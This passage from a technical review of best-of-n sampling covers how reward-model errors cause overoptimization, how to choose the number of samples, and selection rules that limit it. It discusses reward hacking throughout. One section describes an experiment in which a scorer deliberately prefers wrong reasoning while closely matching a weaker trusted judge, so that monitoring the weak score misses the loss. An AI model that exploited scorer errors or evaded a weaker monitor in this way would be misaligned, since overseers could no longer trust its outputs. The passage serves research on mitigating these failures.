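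|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising | Rising |
| Reward hacking (rises, then falls) | Rising | Falling |
| Reward grokking (falls, then rises) | Falling | Rising |
| Immediate decline | Falling | Falling |

The highest scores determine whether true reward rises or falls at large n. The lowest scores are a less reliable guide to whether a second sample helps, because that depends on the whole ranking. For example, if true reward climbs steadily to a peak at the 20th percentile of scores and then declines steadily, the table would suggest that true reward rises and then falls as n grows, but best-of-2 is already worse than a single answer.

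### A deliberately misaligned reward model

In each case so far, the scorer's errors are accidental. An informal experiment on competition mathematics tested the effect of a scorer designed to prefer worse reasoning.

The experimenter first trained classifiers to distinguish reasoning that led to correct answers from reasoning that didn't, and used them to select among solutions written by weak models. As n grew, the share of correct solutions often rose and then fell. The next step was to combine a weak classifier's score with that of a stronger one, built on a model specialized in mathematics:

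combined score = (1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

Because of the minus sign, a lower score from the stronger model raises a solution's combined score. When ε is small, this changes which solution the scorer selects only if the weak scores are nearly tied. For example, suppose one solution has a weak score of 0.90 and a strong score of 0.95, and another has 0.89 and 0.10. With ε = 0.05, their combined scores are 0.81 and 0.84, so the scorer selects the second. That solution is probably wrong, but its weak score is only 0.01 lower than the first's.

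In the experiment, a small ε lowered correctness substantially before the weak score fell noticeably. Monitoring only the weak score would have missed most of this drop. A larger n gives such a scorer more near-ties to exploit, and less selection would have been safer.

The results show that a scorer can agree closely with a trusted but weaker judge and still make selection harmful. They don't measure how strongly a model could favor bad reasoning undetected in practice, because the setup is artificial. The experimenter wrote the preference for bad reasoning into the formula and did not train the strong model to imitate the weak one.

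### Telling the causes apart

The most useful evidence is a pool of answers with both proxy and true rewards. An engineer can sort each prompt's answers by proxy reward and plot average true reward against rank, paying particular attention to the top ranks.

| What the measurements show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| True reward keeps rising by a steady fraction of the gain in proxy reward | Independent noise |
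| True reward rises, then drifts back towards its value at n = 1 | Heavy-tailed error, or a rare fault that has only begun to show |
| True reward falls below its value at n = 1 | Error that depends on quality |
| Top-scoring answers to many prompts share an odd feature | A specific fault in the reward model |
| A weak judge's scores hold steady while correctness falls | An error that the judge shares or cannot see |

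To summarize the top of the ranking, Gui and colleagues take the average true reward of the highest-scoring answers and subtract the average for all answers. A negative result means the top answers are worse on average than random ones. For the top eighth of answers, the result was negative in six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on the short Python problems. For large n the top eighth is too broad, so the engineer has to look at roughly the top 1/n.

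If the highest-scoring answers are bad, the next step is to read them. A rare fault often has a recognizable form, such as extreme length, whereas random errors should have little in common. For right-or-wrong tasks, it also helps to plot the logarithm of the share of wrong answers scoring above s as a function of s. If the errors are independent of quality, a curve that bends steadily downwards suggests a Gaussian-like tail, a straight line suggests an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens out suggests a heavy tail.

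The distribution of proxy rewards is much less informative than measures that use labels. Gui and colleagues compared ways of predicting where a lower cap on n would improve results on held-out data, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true reward of the top answers scored 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the highest proxy rewards, which requires no labels, scored 0.36.

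Papers use "heavy-tailed" in different senses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term for distributions with rare but enormous values, so a prompt that is heavy-tailed in one sense may not be in the other.

The input format is also worth checking before blaming the reward model. When Gui and colleagues tested Tulu-3 8B without the question, the top 1% of answers were 3.1 percentage points less accurate than average, whereas with the usual input they were 5.4 points more accurate. The changed chat format may have been to blame.

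## Choosing the number of samples for a reward model

Each extra sample makes a batch more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. The best n balances these effects. Recent theorems show how it depends on the reference policy, the reward model and the amount of preference data. The constants in these theorems are too loose to give a value of n for a real system, so an engineer still needs true labels to choose it.

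### Two opposing terms

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, gave the first theoretical analysis of how much true reward best-of-n can lose when the reward model is imperfect. They fix a prompt and choose a comparator, which is any policy worth matching. The regret is the comparator's average true reward minus that of best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and a logarithm, they proved that

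regret ≤ C/n + √(n × ε²)

C is the coverage coefficient, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's answers, so ε is on the same scale as the rewards.

C is the comparator's probability of giving an answer divided by the reference policy's, averaged over the comparator's answers. For example, if the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and the comparator gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, then each correct answer is ten times as likely under the comparator and C = 10. The first term, C/n, falls as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's.

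The second term limits the loss from scoring errors. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so the average squared error of the answers it returns is at most n × ε². Their average error is at most the square root of that, or ε√n. The loss comes close to this limit only if the largest errors fall on the highest-scoring answers. For example, suppose one answer in 400 is worthless but gets full marks, and the reward model scores all the others perfectly. Then ε = 0.05. Best-of-64 returns a worthless answer at most 15% of the time, which lowers the average reward by at most 0.15, while the second term is 0.4.

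The sum of the two terms is smallest where its slope, −C/n² + ε/(2√n), is zero:

n = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

With C = 10, an error of 0.05 gives a best n near 54, and an error of 0.01 gives one near 159.

| n | Bound on regret, ε = 0.05 | Bound on regret, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| 54 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 159 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.59 | 0.33 |

If a reward model is five times as accurate, the best n is therefore about three times as large. If C is eight times as large, because good answers are rarer, the best n is four times as large.

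These values of n are illustrations, not recommendations. Regret can't exceed 1 here, so a bound above 1 is uninformative, and even the lowest bound for ε = 0.05 is a weak guarantee. The calculation also omits a factor of about ln(1/ε²) that multiplies C in the full theorem. Including it moves the best n from 54 to about 180 and from 159 to about 700, and the unknown constants could move it further.

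### A tighter bound for right-or-wrong tasks

C is an average, so it can be small even if the comparator gives a few answers far more often than the reference policy does. Huang and colleagues also consider the uniform coverage coefficient, U, which is the largest ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference policy's for any answer. With U, the first term of the bound becomes e^(−n/U), which falls much faster than C/n as n grows.

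When answers are either right or wrong, the two coefficients can be equal. In the example with 10% correct answers, every ratio is 10, so U is also 10. The best n is then about 31 for an error of 0.05 and 49 for 0.01, and the bounds on regret fall to 0.32 and 0.08. Fewer samples are enough because a batch of 31 contains a correct answer 96% of the time.

For open-ended answers, U is usually much larger than C. Suppose a comparator has a ratio of 2 on 99% of its answers and 800 on the remaining 1%. Then C is about 10 but U is 800, so the tighter bound is useless unless n is in the thousands.

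### In what sense best-of-n is suboptimal

Some regret is unavoidable with an imperfect reward model. Huang and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that can only draw answers, score them and look up their probabilities, there is some problem on which its regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

The best possible guarantee is therefore proportional to ε. Even with the ideal n, the guarantee for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger when ε is small. If better training made ε 1,000 times smaller, the best possible guarantee would also become 1,000 times smaller, but the guarantee for best-of-n would become only 100 times smaller.

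A better proof can't close this gap, because for every n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a small C on which the regret of best-of-n is at least about ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. When n is small, no algorithm could learn enough from so few samples to match the comparator. When n is large, selection exploits errors on rare answers. Best-of-n can find better answers only by raising n, but it can limit overoptimization only by lowering n. The paper's own algorithm controls the two separately and achieves the better rate.

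Best-of-n is suboptimal in the worst case, but this does not mean it does badly on ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues also tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with about 20,000 answers to each prompt. At n = 8,192, its accuracy was often statistically indistinguishable from their algorithm's. They suspect this is because all these tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which the tighter bound applies.

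The choice of reward model mattered far more. With answers from Mistral-7B to competition mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with a 3-billion-parameter reward model more than doubled accuracy compared with a single answer. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and the same policy, problems and n, it lowered accuracy by a fifth.

### Optimal when judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block object to this analysis's use of average reward and squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects. And where people can only say which of two answers they prefer, nobody observes a numerical true reward, so its average means little. Sriraman and Block replace average reward with win rate against the reference policy, and squared error with pairwise error, which is the chance that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random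 answers is better. If only one of them rates the answers as tied, that counts as half a disagreement.

Ignoring constants and logarithms again, their bound on the regret in win rate is

n × pairwise error + uncovered share

The uncovered share is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds n times the reference policy's. If a comparator draws only from the best tenth of the reference policy's answers, giving each 10 times the probability that the reference policy does, the uncovered share is 1 − n/10 up to n = 10 and zero for larger n. With a pairwise error of 1%, the best n is 10, and the bound is 0.1.

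Sriraman and Block then proved a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value this sum can take. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches that value up to a logarithmic factor, so no other algorithm can guarantee substantially lower regret. They also showed that other algorithms can't succeed with substantially fewer samples.

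The two results are compatible because one concerns average reward and the other win rate. Huang and colleagues' hard problems involve answers that are rare under the reference policy and strongly affect the average reward but hardly affect the win rate. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers have a true reward of 1, and the rest range from 0 to 0.1. A policy that always returns the best of the rest, with a reward of 0.1, wins 99% of its comparisons with single reference answers. One that always returns an answer with a reward of 1 has ten times the average reward, but its win rate is only 99.5%, counting ties as half.

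Win rate is therefore the natural measure for chat, summaries and creative writing, where the evidence consists of preferences between answers. For these tasks, Sriraman and Block's result is a good reason to tune n before trying anything more complicated. Average reward is more suitable when the size of a success or failure matters. A policy that gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time loses at most one point of win rate because of it, however bad the answer is. On right-or-wrong tasks the choice of measure hardly matters, since each extra point of accuracy adds exactly half a point of win rate.

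Both analyses assume that the right n is known and show that true quality can fall when n is too large, but neither can be used to find the n at which quality peaks for a real reward model. On MATH-500, the Tulu-3 8B reward model misranked 26% of the pairs that contained one correct and one wrong answer. At that error rate, the first term of Sriraman and Block's bound exceeds 1 from n = 4 onwards, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those values of n. Yet Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n accuracy with this reward model kept rising until n = 64.

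### How preference data limits n

These bounds take the reward model's error as given. Aouad and colleagues instead start from M, the number of human comparisons in its training data. In their law, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy. At first K is the smaller number, and more selection helps. Once K exceeds ln M, only more data can help.

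The logarithm comes from the expected maximum of many Gaussian values. In this model, every possible answer has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. At most about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, so even perfect use of the data can only pick the best of those. The expected maximum of m Gaussian values exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln m), which gives the ceiling on the gain described earlier, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

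To show what is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers. This gives the group's full ranking, so a policy can pick the best relevant answer in the group. About p√(2M) of the answers are relevant, so the gain is close to σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))) when p√(2M) is large.

For large M, these upper and lower limits on the gain differ by a factor of only about √2. But n grows exponentially with KL, so this gap makes a huge difference to n. The next table converts both limits into values of n for 300,000 comparisons, using invented values of p.

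| Relevant share p | n from the lower limit | n from the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 210 | 160,000 |

Nobody knows p for a real task, which widens the range further. In theory, the useful n grows roughly at a rate between the square root of M and M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify between about three and ten times as many samples. The ceiling flattens but never falls, so it can show when more samples stop helping but not when they start to do harm.

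They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how the gain depends on M. They recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any n for proxies of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and for values of M from 600 to 300,000. They then fitted the line a + b√(ln M) to these peaks, using ten values of M in each setting. The line explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels.

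The fits are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √M explained only 80% of the variation, and growth in proportion to M only 57%. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because both fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, although √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger ones. The researchers increased M only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the test can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

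The fits describe the height of the peak but not its position, which is their main limitation for choosing n, so they don't support calculating n from M. They do support using a small n with a reward model trained on little data, and measuring the peak again after training on much more data.

### Finding n from true labels

In practice, the choice of n has to be based on measurements. The following procedure combines the methods proposed by Gui et al. and Khalaf et al.

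1. Choose a few hundred prompts that resemble real use and played no part in training the reward model. For each one, draw several times as many answers as the largest n under consideration.
2. Score every answer with the reward model, and get true labels from an answer key, from people, or from a judge that is too expensive to use on every request.
3. Split the prompts into two halves. On the first half, estimate the average true reward at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, using the unbiased estimator for pools of answers.
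4. Find the peak, and set n to the smallest value whose true reward is within measurement error of it.
5. Solve HedgeTune's condition, described below, for a more exact position of the peak.
6. Compare the chosen n with the current setting on the second half.
7. Repeat the analysis for separate groups of prompts.

Step 6 matters because the best n on one set of prompts is partly luck. Gui and colleagues tried a similar split on 65 combinations of task and reward model. They lowered n below 32 only if, on the first half of the data, the four answers ranked highest out of 32 were worse than average. On the other half, this rule raised scores by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. In the six code combinations whose top-ranked answers were worse than average overall, the improvement was 9.2 points.

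Noise can end the search for n too early if the rule is to stop as soon as one more sample brings no gain. The 65th sample replaces the current winner only one time in 65, so it barely changes the average, and noise can easily hide the difference. Comparing n with 2n is more reliable than comparing n with n + 1.

### HedgeTune's condition

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak by solving an equation. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy reward. With the quantile density derived earlier, the average true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u) × n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. At the peak, the derivative of this integral with respect to n is zero:

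∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive when u is above e^(−1/n) and negative below it, so raising n slightly moves probability from answers below that point to answers above it. For n = 24, that point is the 96th percentile. The condition holds when the answers that gain probability are exactly as good, on a weighted average, as those that lose it.

The algorithm takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards and converts the proxy rewards to quantiles. It then replaces the integral with a sum over the answers, uses a standard method such as bisection to find the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds n to a whole number. When the data cover several prompts, it makes sense to calculate the quantiles within each prompt, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

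As an invented example, suppose true reward is r(u) = u − 0.25u^100, where u is the score's percentile written as a fraction. True reward rises to 0.96 at about the 97th percentile, then falls to 0.75 at the highest score. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n+k), so the average true reward is n/(n+1) − 0.25n/(n+100).

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.790 |
| 16 | 0.907 |
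| 24 | 0.912 |
| 64 | 0.887 |
| 256 | 0.816 |

HedgeTune's condition gives n = 23.75, which rounds to 24. Best-of-16 achieves more than 99% of the maximum with a third fewer samples, so it would usually be the better choice.

The condition also holds at the bottom of a dip, and a curve that turns twice has two solutions. If the true reward only rises or only falls, there is no solution, and the best n is the largest one tested or 1, respectively. It is therefore important to look at the whole curve before trusting a solution. The algorithm is also no more accurate than its labels. At n = 64 the boundary is at the 98.4th percentile, so only one or two of 100 labelled answers to a prompt lie above it. For plain best-of-n, an engineer who has already plotted the curve from a large pool learns little more from HedgeTune. It is more useful for selection rules with a continuous setting, which Khalaf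 and colleagues tune in the same way.

### Does one n suit every prompt?

In Huang and colleagues' bound, C and ε are specific to each prompt. Prompts whose good answers are rare need a larger n, and those that the reward model scores inaccurately need a smaller one. Huang and colleagues regard this as a serious practical problem because a user may have no way of knowing at what n overoptimization begins for a particular prompt.

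An average over all prompts can hide large differences between them. Suppose the reward model ranks answers perfectly on half the prompts, where r(u) = u, but its top scores are misleading on the other half, where r(u) = u − 0.8u^20.

| n | Reliable half | Misleading half | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.673 | 0.753 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.652 | 0.776 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.254 | 0.625 |

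The best single n is 9, which is too large for the misleading prompts and too small for the reliable ones. Using n = 5 on the misleading prompts and n = 256 on the reliable ones would raise the average from 0.776 to 0.835. This works only if the two kinds of prompt can be separated without their true labels, for example because one half is code and the other is mathematics. Each group also needs enough labelled prompts to measure its peak.

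Another approach is to let the scores for each prompt decide when to stop. As *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) points out, some prompts yield a strong candidate after a few samples while others need many, so a uniform n can waste compute. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose drawing a first batch and adding a second only if the expected improvement is worth its cost. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, then m more draws raise the expected quantile by

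(1 − u) − (1 − u^(m+1)) / (m + 1)

If the best sample so far is at the 80th percentile (u = 0.80), eight more draws add about 10 percentile points on average, compared with only 0.15 at u = 0.98. The program estimates u from the first batch's scores and a regression fitted to other prompts. The cost includes waiting time, which the program predicts from how long the first batch took. In simulations, this rule achieved the same proxy reward as best-of-n at a lower total cost.

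These rules save compute, but they don't make the scores more trustworthy. If the reward model overrates an answer in the first batch, the program may stop and return it. The maximum number of samples should therefore be chosen using true labels, and the stopping rule can decide how many each prompt uses. The combination should be tested separately on labelled prompts, because it doesn't always return the same answer as plain best-of-n at the maximum.

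## Changing the selection rule to limit overoptimization

If drawing more samples lowers the true reward, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer. An engineer with enough true labels can find the n at which the true reward peaks and use plain best-of-n there. Researchers have also proposed other selection rules that allow a large n but rely less on the highest score. Most of these rules have their own setting, and tuning it usually takes the same labels. A fair test therefore compares the tuned rule with best-of-n at its best n. Many published comparisons instead use best-of-n at a very large n, which may be far past the peak.

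Some of the rules need only the scores. Ensembles need several reward models, and a method called caution needs one extra trained network.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n answers as usual, then picks one at random, favouring high scores:

probability of returning answer i = e^(score of i / λ) / (sum of e^(score / λ) over all n answers)

The setting λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, all n answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is the same as taking a single answer from the reference policy.

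Suppose n is 3 and the draws are the long answer, the plain answer and the vague answer about the Moon. Their proxy rewards are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.3, and their true rewards are 0.4, 1.4 and 0.2.

| λ | Long | Plain | Vague | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (best-of-3) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 22% | 4% | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 56% | 31% | 14% | 1.32 | 0.68 |
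| 2 | 45% | 33% | 22% | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.03 | 0.67 |

The soft rule does much better than best-of-3 here because it sometimes returns the plain answer. But best-of-2 has an average true reward of 0.73 over the three possible pairs, which is higher than the soft rule reaches at any value of λ. Best-of-2 avoids the overrated answer a third of the time and never returns the vague one.

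Unlike best-of-n, the soft rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ tuned for one reward model may not suit another. Converting scores to percentiles removes this problem.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, as n grows, the rule's output approaches the tilted distribution with the same λ, which has the highest average proxy reward for its KL divergence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most

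sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At n = 64 this is 0.21 nats for λ = 0.25, which is fairly close. For λ = 0.1 it is 86 nats, which guarantees nothing, and reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 55,000 samples. The guarantee concerns the score and not the true reward, so it doesn't show that the rule prevents overoptimization.

The rule limits overoptimization by capping how much it can raise any answer's probability. With scores between 0 and 1, the cap is a factor of e^(1/λ), however large n is. For λ = 0.5 this is about 7.4, whereas best-of-n can multiply the probability of a top-scoring answer by up to n.

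Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A 1-billion-parameter model generated up to 256 answers to each prompt, and a language model judge provided the true reward. With a weak reward model, best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and the soft rule reduced the decline. The effect was small, since harmlessness stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a strong reward model, harmlessness rose above 0.8. Their theory also predicts that plain best-of-n is better when the reward model has no error, because randomness can then only lower the reward.

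Khalaf and colleagues tune λ using the condition that, at its best value, true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the returned answers. If the covariance is positive, higher scores still tend to mean better answers, and λ should be lower. In an experiment where they made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft rule had about 10% more true reward than best-of-n at the same n, from n ≈ 50 onwards. With their trained reward models, the tuned soft rule reached the peak of the curve, but best-of-n with a well-chosen n does too.

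### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose randomizing the number of samples. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Adding one ensures there is always an answer to return, and the average number of samples is μ + 1.

To find the effect on an answer at quantile u, average the usual density n·u^(n−1) over the random n. The result is

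(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u−1))

This is nearly an exponential function of u, so Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the tilted distribution when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as percentiles are. If the two have the same average score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. The rule has only one setting, and it doesn't need the large n that soft best-of-n needs at low temperatures.

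The improvement over ordinary best-of-n is tiny, however. On evenly spread scores, best-of-n is already within about 0.02 nats of the optimum at n = 4 and 0.002 nats at n = 16. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson multiplies the probability of the top-scoring answer by its average number of samples, μ + 1, so it gives no extra protection against an overrated answer. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, its true reward rose and then fell, as it did with best-of-n. Its practical advantage is that μ varies continuously, so the average number of samples can be a fraction, such as 2.5.

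### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, to limit overoptimization as n grows. It needs scores between 0 and a known maximum R, and a caution parameter, written κ here. It works as follows.

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average excess over t is exactly κ. An answer's excess is its score minus t, or zero if it scores below t.
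3. Give each answer a weight equal to its excess divided by κ. The weights average 1.
4. Go through a batch of answers in order, accepting each one with probability equal to its excess divided by R − t. Return the first accepted answer.

The algorithm aims to multiply each answer's probability by its weight. The theory uses a fresh batch for step 4, but the experiments reuse the first batch. If no answer is accepted, the algorithm as written draws one more answer and returns it without any selection, while the experiments use best-of-n instead.

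Suppose n is 4, R is 1 and the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| κ | Threshold t | Weight at 0.2 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.7 | Weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.81 |

At κ = 0.05, all the weight goes to the top answer, as in best-of-4. A larger κ lowers the threshold and spreads the weight more evenly. At κ = 0.1, step 4 accepts the answer scoring 0.9 with probability 0.3/0.4 = 75% and the one scoring 0.7 with probability 25%.

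Trivial differences in score also have little effect on the algorithm. If all the scores lie within 0.05 of one another and κ is 0.1, every weight is between 0.5 and 1.5. Best-of-n would always return the top answer, even if its score were only 0.001 higher than the next.

No weight can exceed 1 + R/κ, whatever n is. With R = 1 and κ = 0.1, the maximum is 11. If one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, the algorithm returns such answers at most about 1.1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. In this algorithm, κ sets the strength of selection, and n only has to be large enough to estimate the threshold and find an answer to accept, which takes a few times R/κ samples. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning κ and making n as large as the available computation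 allows.

The weights come from a penalty on the coverage coefficient C, which measures how much more often a policy gives its answers than the reference policy does. The algorithm approximates the policy with the highest value of

average proxy reward − κ × (C − 1)/2

The penalty makes sense because a reward model with mean squared error ε² can be wrong by as much as ε√C on average over a policy's answers. A policy that concentrates on rare answers has a large C, so its high score is less reliable. The "pessimism" in the algorithm's name refers to this penalty, which is also why the algorithm reaches the best possible regret rate. Best-of-n does not reach that rate in the worst case.

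The linear weights also reduce the number of samples needed. Rejection sampling, the method in step 4, could draw from the tilted distribution too, but it would need about e^(R/λ) samples. That is about 22,000 for R/λ = 10, while InferenceTimePessimism needs a few dozen at R/κ = 10.

### Tests of InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and on competition problems from MATH. They used four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters and four reference policies. The next table shows the percentage changes in accuracy for Mistral-7B relative to a single answer.

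| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

InferenceTimePessimism avoids the clear loss that best-of-n suffers with OASST, the weakest reward model, but gains less than best-of-n with ArmoRM. Across all 44 combinations of task, policy and reward model, it did better than best-of-n in 28, worse in 15 and the same in one, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. With ArmoRM on GSM8K, it did worse for all four policies.

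These comparisons favour the algorithm because they use the best κ for each combination but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is properly tuned. Sriraman and Block interpret the same results as showing that tuned best-of-n mostly did better, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples. The algorithm's remaining advantage is that its accuracy hardly fell as n grew, so an engineer who misjudges n loses little accuracy, although κ still needs tuning.

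The choice of reward model still mattered more than the selection rule. On GSM8K, with OASST as the reward model, replacing best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism improved the result by 16 points, while keeping best-of-8,192 and replacing OASST with ArmoRM improved it by 76.

Huang and colleagues looked at one GSM8K problem to see why ArmoRM didn't need protection from overoptimization. Its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always choose a correct answer, and pessimism could only make the selection worse. They also tried their algorithm on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, but with 128 prompts and five repetitions the results were too noisy to separate it from best-of-n. This gap is significant because their theory predicts the algorithm's largest advantage on tasks that aren't simply right or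 wrong.

### A simpler penalty

Sriraman and Block propose a variant for people who care about win rate. It lets a policy make an answer up to M times as likely as the reference policy does, where the engineer sets M, and penalizes only the probability above that limit.

If the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy from multiplying any answer's probability by more than M, the policy with the highest proxy win rate draws evenly from the top 1/M of the reference policy's answers. With M = 16, a program can approximate this by drawing 1,600 samples and picking at random among the top 100. The proxy win rate is about 97%, compared with 94% for best-of-16, which also can't multiply any probability by more than 16. The extra three points require 100 times as many samples.

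They prove that, with a well-chosen penalty, their variant has the best possible guarantee on win rate, and that this guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse by this measure. The variant needs no extra training and little more computation than best-of-n. However, they support it with a theorem rather than an experiment. They also prove that tuned best-of-n already has an optimal guarantee, so the variant protects against choosing too large an n but isn't guaranteed to reach a higher peak win rate.

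### What caution costs when the score is right

A selection rule that uses only scores cannot distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one with the same score. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers score 1 and the rest score 0.5. The next table shows how often each rule returns an answer that scores 1.

| Rule | Share of returned answers that score 1 |
|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 92% |
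| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.1, very large n | 60% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.5, very large n | 2.7% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, κ = 0.01, very large n | 50% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, κ = 0.1, very large n | 6% |
| Even draw from the top 1/16, very large n | 16% |

The cautious rules discard most of the high scorers, which hurts the user if those are brilliant proofs and protects the user if they are worthless answers with inflated scores. Lowering n involves the same tradeoff, and best-of-6 returns a high scorer about 6% of the time. Only information from outside the scores can improve this tradeoff for a given prompt.

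In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make the related criticism that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalizes every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. Ensembles and the paper's own method are meant to distinguish these cases.

### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. The idea is that models trained separately may agree on ordinary answers but disagree on answers that exploit one model's faults. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores:

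- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, called uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Suppose five reward models score a plain answer 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and a long, misleading answer 1.9, 1.8, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.7. The long answer has the higher mean, 1.56 compared with 1.06, so selecting by the mean picks it. The worst-case rule picks the plain answer, because its lowest score is 0.9 and the long answer's is 0.4. The uncertainty-weighted rule picks the plain answer only if it multiplies the variance by more than about 1.5.

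Coste and colleagues followed the design of the original experiment by Gao and colleagues, but with open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

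With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization. The mean rule led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. At n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and 70% to 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data.

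The 70% gain was measured at one very large n. Where a single reward model had already passed its peak, part of the gain would disappear if the engineer used a smaller n. The worst-case rule also has nothing to tune, so it is useful when there are too few true labels to find the best n.

The main objection to ensembles is that their members share errors. The worst-case rule works only if at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. If the third model in the example had scored the long answer 1.6 instead of 0.4, all three rules would have picked it, unless the variance had a very large weight. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons are likely to pick up the same biases from them, such as a preference for length. Randomly flipped labels are an easy test of an ensemble because they don't push all five models towards the same kind of bad answer.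 Yu and colleagues cite later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

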